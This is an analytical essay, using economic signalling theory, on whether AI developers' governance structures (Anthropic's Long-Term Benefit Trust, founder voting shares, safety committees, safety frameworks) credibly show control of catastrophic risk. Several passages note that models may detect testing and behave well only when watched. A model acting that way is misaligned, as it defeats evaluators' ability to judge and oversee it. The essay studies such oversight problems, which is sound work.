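# Do Corporate Governance Structures Credibly Signal Control of Catastrophic AI Risk?

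## What insiders know and what investors and regulators want to know

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, filed the public prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026. The company gave 93 of the 335 pages to risks and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It added that the harm from a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. In a September draft, Anthropic also conceded that models may notice when they are being tested, which limits how well the company can judge their safety (Hindustan Times, *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). Investors could not examine these dangers for themselves. The company asked them to rely on an unusual division of power, in which seven co-founders hold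 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters and an independent trust elects most of the board. Anthropic also warned that its governance may make it difficult for shareholders to replace directors (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (2026), argued that shareholders must have faith that the founders will do the right thing. The offering nevertheless raised $81.3 billion, and trading began on 19 November (The Tech Portal, 2026, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*).

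Frontier developers such as Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, point to their boards, committees, trusts and published policies as evidence that they manage catastrophic risk. Investors and regulators mostly cannot inspect that risk, so they treat these structures as signals, or visible facts from which they infer what they cannot see. Whether the inference is sound depends on what the structures are, what insiders know, and what the outsiders want to find out.

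### The parts of a governance structure

A board of directors oversees a company on its owners' behalf. It appoints the chief executive, whom it can also dismiss, and approves the largest decisions, but leaves daily operations to management. At most companies the shareholders elect the directors, so whoever holds the votes has indirect power over the chief executive. Anthropic's trust also has indirect power. Its trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained, but they can elect and remove most of the directors. A control right is a legal power of this kind, such as the power to appoint or remove directors or to stop the training or release of a model.

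A board committee is a small group of directors who handle one subject for the whole board, such as the accounts or executives' pay. A safety committee oversees the safety of the company's models. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's committee for safety and risk had two members when the company filed its prospectus: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

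Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quoted the company's wording of this duty. The programmer Willison (2026) traced the public purpose through Anthropic's incorporation documents, where it has for some years been to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The duty does not fix how much weight each interest gets, so directors could claim to have met it whether they delayed a model for safety's sake or released it on time.

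A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards they require. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounted that Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and that other developers followed. The developer tests a new model for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the results determine how strong the safeguards must be. As Obsolete described the commitment in 2025, a company whose model proves too risky will hold it back until those safeguards are in place. Developers write these policies themselves and can change them.

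A company must publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public. In the United States, it files the prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, and must describe its "risk factors". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, defined these as the things that could hurt shareholders' investments. By that definition, harm to people who hold no shares counts only if it also hurts the company, for instance through a lawsuit or a lost customer.

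### Catastrophic risk and ordinary business risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties, very large economic loss or loss of human control over AI systems. Every company also runs more ordinary risks, such as key staff leaving or a product failing. These events happen often enough for managers and insurers to estimate the risk, and the company bears most of the loss.

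Because catastrophes are rare, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. If one developer runs a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe each year and another runs a 1-in-100 chance, the second is ten times as dangerous, but both will most likely get through their first ten years without one. An outsider who looks only at their records probably won't be able to tell which is safer.

The harm would also fall mostly on people outside the company. Suppose that a developer worth $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its offer price, runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. (The probability and the damage are invented, and nobody has established the real ones.) The expected damage is $10 billion a year. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so their part of the expected loss is at most $1 billion a year, and at least $9 billion falls on other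 people. Outsiders therefore have much less reason to trust the company's judgment about how much to spend on prevention than they would with an ordinary risk, where the people who decide also suffer most of the loss if they get it wrong.

### Hidden types and hidden actions

Information asymmetry means that insiders know something relevant that outsiders do not. Staff at a frontier developer can know the results of unpublished tests, the near misses, the exceptions managers have allowed and how often somebody overruled a safety team. Outsiders know only what the company publishes and what leaks. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July went to safety work, Hindustan Times reported. Outsiders could not have worked out that figure themselves and cannot easily tell whether the week was typical.

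Insiders have gaps in their knowledge too. If a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested, its developer may be as badly misled as anyone else, and the company cannot correct this by being more candid.

When insiders do know more, economists distinguish two forms of the problem. The first is a hidden type, a fixed quality that outsiders cannot see. For example, the seller of a used car knows whether the gearbox slips but the buyer does not, and the car's condition is settled before they meet. Suppose half the cars on offer are sound and worth $10,000, and the other half are faulty and worth $4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart and does not like to gamble will pay at most the average, $7,000. The owner of a sound car then has good reason to keep it off the market, or to look for proof of its condition that the owner of a faulty car could not afford to give.

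Hidden action is what a person or firm does, after others have trusted it, that they cannot see. For example, a driver who buys theft insurance may stop locking his car because the insurer will bear the loss. The insurer could not have discovered this by examining him before the sale, because he was still locking his car then.

Both problems arise with AI. A developer's hidden type is how careful it is. For simplicity, the worked examples use two types, a careful developer that controls catastrophic risk well and a careless one that does not. A developer's hidden action is what it does after investors have bought shares or a regulator has let it proceed. For example, it might secretly cut a month of testing to match a rival's release date.

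The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A used-car buyer needs a way to tell sound cars from faulty ones before paying. An insurer needs a way to influence how a driver behaves once insured, perhaps by making the driver pay the first part of any loss. A trust that founders set up in a company's early years may be good evidence of their character at the time but poor evidence of what their managers will do five years later with a competitor ahead of them. Conversely, founders who cared little about safety might accept strong outside directors to please a regulator, and those directors might then keep the company careful despite its founders.

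### What each audience wants to infer

Investors want to know how the risk will affect their returns. In *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research said the more immediate question for investors was what misbehaving models mean for a company's ability to grow. After an accident, a developer can lose customers or face lawsuits and new rules. A serious failure elsewhere in the industry could also hurt the developer by turning the public against the whole industry.

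A strong safety structure is ambiguous to an investor. It may lower the chance of an expensive accident, but it may also lead directors to turn down revenue that a conventional board would have taken. The risk of lost revenue is presumably why Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit form could cause some investors to discount the stock. Two investors could agree about how well a structure works and disagree about whether it makes the shares worth more. The very worst outcomes hardly affect an investor's assessment. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi compared Anthropic's shares with its bonds and remarked that the two would perform identically if the company killed everyone.

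Regulators responsible for public safety want to know about harm to the public, whatever happens to the share price. A safeguard that costs shareholders $5 billion and reduces expected harm to everyone else by $50 billion is worthwhile to a regulator, but it is a loss to investors unless customers or the law reward it. A document written for one audience can therefore serve the other poorly. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, called for a second kind of prospectus for AI, arguing that the existing one is concerned with what could go wrong for investors.

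### Control, effort and the level of risk

Suppose an outsider does take a governance structure as good news. There are still three different things that the news might be about.

A firm may be able to control its risk, meaning it has the staff, tests, safeguards and legal powers to find a dangerous model and stop it. It may be trying to control its risk. Or the risk that remains after whatever the firm does may in fact be low. People easily infer one of these from another, but none guarantees the next. The 6% of research computing that went to safety in Anthropic's sample week is evidence of effort, but it does not establish that the work succeeded, let alone that the remaining danger is small. A board may have full legal power to halt a release and never ask to see a test result, in which case the firm has some of the means of control and is not using them.

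The level of risk depends on how capable a developer's models are, as well as on the developer's effort and control. A careless developer carries little catastrophic risk if its models are too weak to do great harm. The developer with the most capable models may try harder than its rivals, control its models better, and still carry more risk than any of them. Comparing two companies' governance therefore does not show which company is more dangerous. Regulators care most about the level of risk, and investors care about it so far as it affects their returns, but committees and trusts affect it only indirectly, through effort and control.

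### The argument in six premises

The argument for trusting these signals concludes that an outsider who sees a strong governance structure has good reason to believe that the developer controls catastrophic risk, and can act on that belief. It relies on both forms of hidden information, because adopting the structure is supposed to reveal the developer's type, and the structure is then supposed to keep the developer's later actions in check. The argument depends on six premises.

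1. The structure costs a careless developer more than a careful one. A company that means to rush its releases should find it painful to let directors stop them, while a company that would have stopped anyway gives up little. If the cost is the same for both, careless developers can adopt the structure too, and outsiders can no longer conclude that a company which has it is careful. The public might still benefit, provided that the structure restrains whoever adopts it.

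2. The structure binds management. Somebody other than the managers must be able to stop a training run or a release, and the managers must not be able to take that power away when they dislike how its holder uses it. If they can, the structure gives outsiders no assurance that the company will stay careful under pressure. They keep, at most, some evidence of what the founders intended on the day they signed.

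3. Those who hold the power learn of the risk. A director cannot stop a release for dangers that nobody has told her about. If this premise fails, so does the conclusion that the structure lets the firm control its risk, however sincere the directors and however watertight their powers.

4. What they learn reaches outsiders truthfully. Without this, insiders may be controlling the risk very well, but investors and regulators have no grounds for thinking so beyond the existence of the structure. They also cannot tell when things get worse, short of an accident or a leak.

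5. Someone can measure the risk. If nobody can, then nobody is in a position to conclude that the risk is low, and the two previous premises lose much of their value, because directors can only learn, and companies can only disclose, somebody's guess. Claims about control suffer as well, since a developer that cannot measure a danger will struggle to show that its safeguards reduce it. Claims about effort hold up better. Outsiders with access to the records could still count the money, the staff and the delayed releases.

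6. Investors and regulators have reason and means to act on the signal. Investors need a reason to pay more for a share in a careful developer, and regulators need the legal power to treat one differently. If both are missing, the signal may be perfectly accurate and change nothing. The damage can also spread back to the first premise: a careful developer that earns no reward for a costly structure has less cause to adopt one, and outsiders then cannot take the absence of a structure as a sign of carelessness.

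## How a signal can tell a careful company from a careless one

The argument's first premise is that a strong governance structure burdens a careless developer more than a careful one. This reasoning comes from 1970s economic research on markets in which one side knows more than the other.

### Why good sellers need a signal

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, made used cars the standard example of hidden quality and showed that such a market can shrink step by step. When the owners of the best cars keep them, the average quality of the cars for sale falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

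In Akerlof's formal example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value a car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so both sides could gain from every sale. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value that at three quarters of p and refuse to pay p. The same happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

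Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences as institutions that counteract the problem. Guarantees and brands work badly for catastrophic risk. A guarantee moves the loss to the seller, but a developer cannot pay for damage larger than its own value. A brand protects buyers because they can stop buying when it disappoints them, but a developer could run a high risk for years before anything went wrong. A licence needs a regulator who can already judge the developer. A careful developer that wants to convince outsiders it is careful must therefore look for an action that a careless one would not take.

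### Spence's job market

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when such an act is convincing. In its model, the sender is a job applicant and the receiver is an employer, who cannot observe the applicant's ability before hiring and pays what he expects the applicant to produce. The signal is education, which in the model adds nothing to ability. The critical assumption is that able applicants spend less time, effort or money to get the same education. Without that difference, all applicants facing the same wages for each level of education would choose the same level.

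Suppose that less able applicants produce 1 and more able ones produce 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able applicant gets 1 without education and 2 − y\* with it, so he skips it if y\* is more than 1. A more able applicant gets 2 − y\*/2 with education, so she studies if y\* is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. At 1.5, the more able applicant gets 1.25 with education instead of 1 without it, while the less able one would get 0.5 instead of 1.

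Economists call this a separating equilibrium. The two types act differently, the employer finds his beliefs confirmed, and nobody gains by changing what they do. The signalling can be wasteful, because a threshold of 1.9 sorts applicants no better than one of 1.1 and costs the able ones more. If half the applicants belong to each group, every applicant would be better off without signalling, because the employer would pay them all 1.5.

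The same market can also settle into a pooling equilibrium, in which both groups act alike. Suppose the employer treats anyone below the education threshold as less able and anyone above it as average. If the threshold is low enough, both groups study enough to reach it, because they would lose more in wages by stopping short than they would save on education. Spence concluded that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". These prerequisites can persist even if education costs everybody the same.

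Two features of Spence's model fit AI poorly. First, his job applicants know how much of a burden education would be for them, so in effect they know their own type, but an AI developer may not know its type if nobody can measure the risk. Second, his employer sees how people perform after he hires them and can correct a mistaken belief about diplomas. Investors who believe that a safety committee indicates care will probably get no such correction, since careful and careless developers alike will most likely go for years without a catastrophe. Spence noted that beliefs can persist simply because no data contradict them. Experience is therefore unlikely to show outsiders how much a structure would burden a careless company, so they have to work it out themselves.

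### A committee with a veto and one without

Suppose one developer is careful and another is careless. A reputation for care is worth 10 to either of them, through cheaper capital, more customers and gentler regulators. The numbers are invented, and the unit could be hundreds of millions of dollars. Each developer can set up a board committee with a real veto over releases. Every release the committee stops costs the company 1, and it would stop four of the careful developer's releases and fifteen of the careless one's. The veto would therefore cost the careful developer 4, for a net gain of 6, and the careless one 15, for a net loss of 5. Only the careful developer adopts the veto, so an outsider who sees one can conclude that the company is careful.

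Now suppose that the committee can only give advice. It costs the careful developer 1 and the careless one 1.5, mostly in fees and meetings. If outsiders take it as a sign of care, both developers will set one up. Once outsiders notice this, they will value any company with such a committee at the average, which is 5 if half the developers are careful. Neither company will drop its committee, because outsiders would then assume it was careless. The careful developer nets 4 and the careless one 3.5, and outsiders still can't tell which is which. The costs differ by type, as Spence required, but the difference is too small compared with the reward to deter the careless developer.

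If the reputation is worth 20, even the veto no longer separates the two types, because a careless developer loses 15 by adopting it and gains 20. Suppose there are many developers, half of them careful. As careless ones copy the veto, outsiders trust it less. Copying stops being worthwhile once a third of the careless developers have a veto. A company with a veto is then only 75% likely to be careful, so the reputation is worth 75% of 20, or 15. To separate themselves again, careful developers need a structure that would make a careless one lose more than 20, perhaps a veto that covers training runs as well as releases.

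*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) gives the general rule that the least costly signal able to separate two types costs the weaker type as much as it would gain by imitating the stronger one. If the signal always costs the careful developer 4 for every 15 it costs the careless one, the careful developer's cost must be at least 2.7 when the reward for seeming safe is 10, and at least 5.3 when it is 20. A structure that convinced outsiders when a company was small may therefore be weak evidence once tens of billions of dollars depend on its reputation. But a veto over a more lucrative model also costs more, so whether it still separates the two types depends on whether the reward or the cost grows faster.

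Competition can also make the signal too expensive for the careful developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, warned that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If that risk raises the careful developer's cost from 4 to 12, a reward of 10 no longer covers it. Neither developer then adopts the veto, so outsiders cannot tell the two apart. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats this as a collective action problem, in which even well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices.

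A careless company can copy a careful one's documents more easily than its vetoes. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), a paper on companies that exaggerate their AI abilities, argued that generative AI has made it nearly as easy to write an impressive account of technology that doesn't exist as of technology that does. A safety framework has the same weakness if outsiders judge it by its polish. In the model in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, the weaker sender in some cases uses AI help while the stronger one still works by hand, which shrinks the stronger one's cost advantage. Under some conditions, both then send the same signal. A veto requires a company to give up releases, and a language model can do little to reduce that loss.

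### How far imperfect evidence should move an outsider

In practice, some careful developers never set up a committee, and some careless ones do because a lawyer advised it. An outsider therefore needs to know how much more common committees are among careful developers than among careless ones. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of finding the evidence at a careful developer by the probability of finding it at a careless one. If 90% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones have a committee, the ratio is 1.125. If 60% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones have a stricter kind of committee, the ratio for that kind is 6.

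The outsider multiplies this ratio by the odds she started with. If she thought the company was 50% likely to be careful, her odds were 1 to 1. The common committee raises them to 1.125 to 1, or about 53%. The strict one raises them to 6 to 1, or about 86%. Counting companies gives the same answer. Among 100 careful and 100 careless companies, 70 have the strict committee, and 60 of those are careful. If she had started at 10% instead of 50%, the strict committee would have raised her estimate only to 40%.

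The common committee is more informative when it is missing. Ten of the careful firms and 20 of the careless ones lack it, so a firm without one has only a 33% chance of being careful. A company gains 3 percentage points by having the committee and loses 17 by not having it, which would be reason enough for careless companies to keep one. (If the law required the committee of everybody, the ratio would be 1.)

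Several structures together can also look like stronger evidence than they are. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.125, would raise a 50% probability to about 59%. But if one law firm supplies a committee, a policy and a charter clause as a package, the outsider has closer to one piece of evidence than three. Nobody has real percentages of this kind for frontier developers, because there are only a few such companies and no agreed list of which ones are careful. Still, an outsider can ask how readily a careless company would have adopted the same structure.

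### Promises and silence

A promise to be careful is usually cheap talk, meaning that a careless company can make it as easily as a careful one. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information it can carry.

Suppose that a developer's safety is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Outsiders want an accurate estimate, the developer wants one that is 0.1 too high, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. Outsiders cannot believe a precise figure, because the developer would inflate it, but they can believe a statement that its safety is above or below 0.3. They then estimate 0.65 or 0.15, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is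 equally far from both. Safer developers prefer the higher estimate and less safe ones prefer the lower, so none gains by lying. Once the developer wants an estimate at least 0.25 too high, no statement carries any information, and a company that simply wants the highest estimate it can get is well past that point.

Leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, including one to ensure that products are safe before release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies have good reason to keep security arrangements private, so some of the low scores may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. But because all 16 companies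 had made the commitments, outsiders could not have used them to predict which companies would score well.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the developers themselves design such commitments, define the risks, choose the criteria and interpret the results. The paper also reports that several developers have delayed or restricted releases after internal evaluations. Those decisions are better evidence than the commitments because they required the companies to give something up.

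Disclosure differs from an unverifiable claim if a company can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why outsiders should treat silence about such evidence as a bad sign. Suppose four developers have independently audited safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. If all four keep quiet, outsiders assume each has the average score, 60. The developers with 90 and 70 therefore benefit from publishing. The remaining two average 40, so the one with 50 publishes too, and outsiders correctly infer that the last silent developer has the lowest score.

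This reasoning, which economists call unravelling, holds only if publishing is free and outsiders know that every developer has a score. Ronald Dye (1985) dropped the second condition. Suppose there are eight developers. Four have not been audited and cannot prove it, and their scores would average 60 if they were. The other four have the scores above. The developers with 90 and 70 publish, which leaves six silent developers with an average of about 53. The developer with 50 is now better off staying silent, because outsiders cannot tell a company hiding a poor score from one that has none.

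Dye's case seems the closer fit for frontier AI, since outsiders often do not know which dangerous abilities a developer has tested for. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a paper on hidden quality in AI markets, observes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice and that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmark results while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. Silence about a catastrophic risk is therefore a worse sign when outsiders know that the company tested for it.

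### Four ways to pay for a signal

Spence's job applicants bear the cost of their signal, education, before anyone hires them. Companies can also bear the cost of a signal later, or only if they break their word. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts such signals into four kinds. These match the kinds Quek (2020) derived for relations between states in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next.

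Quek also tested how people respond to each kind. In December 2017 he had 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over territory. He varied the cost of the threat on a scale from 0 to 10 and asked how likely the country was to carry it out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | CSET's examples for AI | Quek's average scores at cost 0, 2 and 10 |
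|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a sender that breaks its word pays | Public commitments to test models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Large investments in testing facilities | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Installment costs | Later, often over time | No | Sustained verification of AI systems | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes, a sender that keeps its word can offset them | Investments in more interpretable models | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

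A threat that cost the sender little was no more credible than a free one, unless the sender could recover the cost by keeping its word. Even a large cost paid in installments did not clearly make a threat more credible than a free one. Still, 54% of the people who read about a free threat in the sunk-cost experiment found it credible, so audiences give some weight to threats that cost nothing. The experiments concerned countries, and they measured whether people believed a threat, not whether they were right to. If the pattern holds for companies, a token safety budget may earn a developer no more trust than a promise alone.

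The usual parts of a governance structure fall under different kinds, and some under more than one.

An advisory board committee is a small installment cost, since the company pays for directors' time every year. Giving the committee a veto also ties the company's hands. The veto burdens the company mainly when the committee blocks a release, so it burdens a careless developer much more than a careful one.

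A charter clause, such as a public purpose or a rule on who elects directors, also binds a company if somebody can enforce it and managers cannot delete it. Otherwise, a careless company could adopt the clause almost as easily as a careful one.

The safety budget a company has already spent is a sunk cost, and the budget it promises for coming years is an installment cost. Quek pointed out that a sender that can stop paying the installments may also need to tie its hands before anyone believes it. The 6% of research computing that Anthropic devoted to safety in its sample week is a sunk cost and does not commit the company to any safety spending in later weeks.

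Imbrie, Daniels and Toner used Anthropic as their example of a delayed release. The company held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, giving up possible revenue. They classed this as an installment cost, which fits while the delay lasts, but afterwards the lost revenue is a sunk cost. Outsiders also need to know why the company waited, because a careless developer would also have waited if its product was not ready.

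Sunk costs can be evidence only of what a developer was like when it incurred them. Tied hands and reducible costs also give the developer a reason to keep its word afterwards, so both can restrain hidden action. CSET cautioned that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, which is a reason to assess each company's costs from that company's position.

### Wealth, weak models and care

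A high cost on its own may prove only that a company is rich. Suppose a $500 million safety budget is a burden of 3 to a rich careless developer and 12 to a poor careful one, and a reputation for care is worth 10 to each. The rich developer would fund the budget and the poor one would not, so an outsider who took the budget as a sign of care would trust the careless company.

Spence's condition offers a reply to this objection. The cost of a signal has to fall as the hidden quality rises, and he noted that this cost may vary with one ability and not another. The burden of a budget depends on a company's wealth, but a veto makes a company give up releases it wanted, and that loss is closer to a measure of care. A rich, careless developer with many risky products has more to lose from a veto than a poor one. I don't think this fully answers the objection, because a very rich company may accept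 even a large loss for the sake of its reputation.

A developer whose models are too weak to be dangerous also gives up little by accepting a veto, because the committee would find little to stop. Accepting the veto shows that a developer expects few conflicts with the committee, but this could be because it controls the risk well or because its models pose little risk regardless of its efforts.

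A veto written into a company's documents creates the gap between 4 and 15 only if the committee finds dangerous releases and stops them. Suppose that managers can overrule the committee half the time, or that it hears of only half the releases it would have stopped. The expected costs fall to 2 for the careful developer and 7.5 for the careless one. With a reward of 10, some careless developers would now copy the veto, until a company with a veto was only 75% likely to be careful. Outsiders would still learn more from the veto than from the advisory committee, but they could no longer be sure that the company was careful.

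## Whether the power to stop a release is binding

The argument's second premise is that a veto binds managers who want to release a model anyway. Those managers might try to remove the veto, outvote its holders, or ignore them and count on staff and investors to side with management. Anthropic and OpenAI are the main test cases, because each has given a separate body power over its board.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

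Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and, in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, presented it as an independent body of five trustees who could balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. The trustees own no Anthropic stock and choose their successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, is a member. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined on 21 October 2026.

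The trust holds one Class T share. The share carries no claim on profits and no vote on most matters, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board's directors.

The seven co-founders hold Anthropic's only Class F share through their company, Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC, so any four of them can decide how to vote the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. The 50.1% stays fixed even if Anthropic issues more ordinary shares, according to thezvi.

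Members of the public buy Class A shares, which have one vote each and together carry the other 49.9%. According to Financial Express, employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters, and business partners hold Class N shares, which ordinarily have no vote.

The trust appoints four of the board's seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). But the founders also have some influence over one of the trust's four seats. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the structure, said that a board committee under the founders' control can help overrule the trust's choice for that seat, according to The Irish Times. This is apparently the nominating committee, which proposes new directors. Nasdaq normally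 requires independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is using an exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it, KSL reported.

Some people say that the trust elects four directors and others say three, partly because the trust shares one of its four seats and cannot fill it without the founders' cooperation. A vacancy added to the confusion. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed three directors whom the trust had elected as of 7 October: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The fourth, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and the trust had not yet replaced him.

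The difference between three and four matters because four votes are a majority of seven. If the trust's four directors vote together to delay a model, they win 4 to 3, but if the director in the shared seat votes with the founders, the other three lose 4 to 3. The vacancy also left the trust without a majority. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board. After Kreps left, the board had three directors from each side, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

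Trustees worried about a model would therefore have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them. Those directors would then have to win a board vote, and the board would have to instruct the managers. Fried also noted in June that some board decisions require more than a simple majority, which further weakens the trust's directors.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can also block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. One known term gives the trustees advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The purpose, loops presumed, was to give them time to act through their directors.

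### How the founders could get rid of the trust

NPR reported that dissolving the trust requires the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore block dissolution. This protects the trust considerably if the trustees quarrel with the chief executive, but not if the founders all agree to dissolve it and enough shareholders vote with them.

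Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees might "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". thezvi likewise concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both accounts suggest that the founders' 50.1% would not decide such a vote by itself, and that the employees' special shares would count.

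The founders and employees have a lot of money at stake in such a dispute. Each founder's holding was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, about $44 million each on average. A delay that lowers the share price would reduce their wealth but not the trustees'. However, the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and thezvi reported that employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on the shares they have pledged to charity. People who have given their shares away have less to lose personally, although a lower price would still leave less for the charities they chose.

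An earlier rule let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent, according to lawyers who worked on the trust, writing in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They called this a "failsafe" for investors, and the required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. If the rule that NPR reported has replaced it, outside investors can no longer dissolve the trust without the founders. That would make the trust safer from outside investors, but not from the founders, whom it is supposed to restrain.

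Outsiders cannot check whether other ways to bypass the trust exist. loops found in October that the trust agreement was not public, and neither was a separate voting agreement that may dictate how the trust elects directors. Outsiders now know at least the dissolution rule from NPR's report. Silence about the rest is a bad sign, because outsiders know that the agreements exist. Anthropic may have innocent reasons for keeping them private, but a company that wanted outsiders to rely on the trust would benefit from publishing them.

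An override would at least be hard to hide. Anthropic could not hold a shareholder vote on abolishing its trust without investors, regulators and the press noticing, and it would probably lose much of the reputation the trust had earned it. So even if the trust cannot stop the founders from overriding it, it is useful because an override would warn outsiders. The founders' influence over the fourth seat is more worrying because they could use it to keep out a strong-willed candidate without anyone outside the company learning that the person had been considered.

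### The case for giving founders the last word

Fried thought that the changes before the listing had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. This fits his argument, made before the founders' share became public, that the investors' "kill switch", their power to end the trust, made the arrangement workable (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). He said that trustees who know others can remove them push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far".

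An investor may find that reassuring, but a trust that can't go too far is also cheaper for a careless developer to copy.

Anthropic justified the founders' control by telling investors that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that their votes protect it from market pressure. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* noted that the plan spreads power among seven people who have worked together for years, whereas SpaceX's listing concentrated it in Elon Musk. Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, although he thinks its members look better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety.

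The public benefit form gives directors some extra protection from investors. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Twitter's directors would have breached their duty by refusing an offer so far above the company's value, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests.

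The argument for founder control is reasonable if the founders are more careful than the shareholders it protects them from. Outsiders cannot assume this, because they are studying the structure to find out whether the founders are careful. Glenn Davis, who directs an association of large American investors, said that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves".

### Five days at OpenAI

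OpenAI has already had a fight of the kind Tallarita described. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled its for-profit business dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and announced that it had lost confidence in him. The directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason for the dismissal.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor, Gioino recounted. Microsoft and venture capital firms also pressed for Altman's return. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* pointed out that the employees held valuable equity in a company then worth more than $80 billion. Altman was chief executive again five days after his dismissal, and two of the directors who had voted against him resigned.

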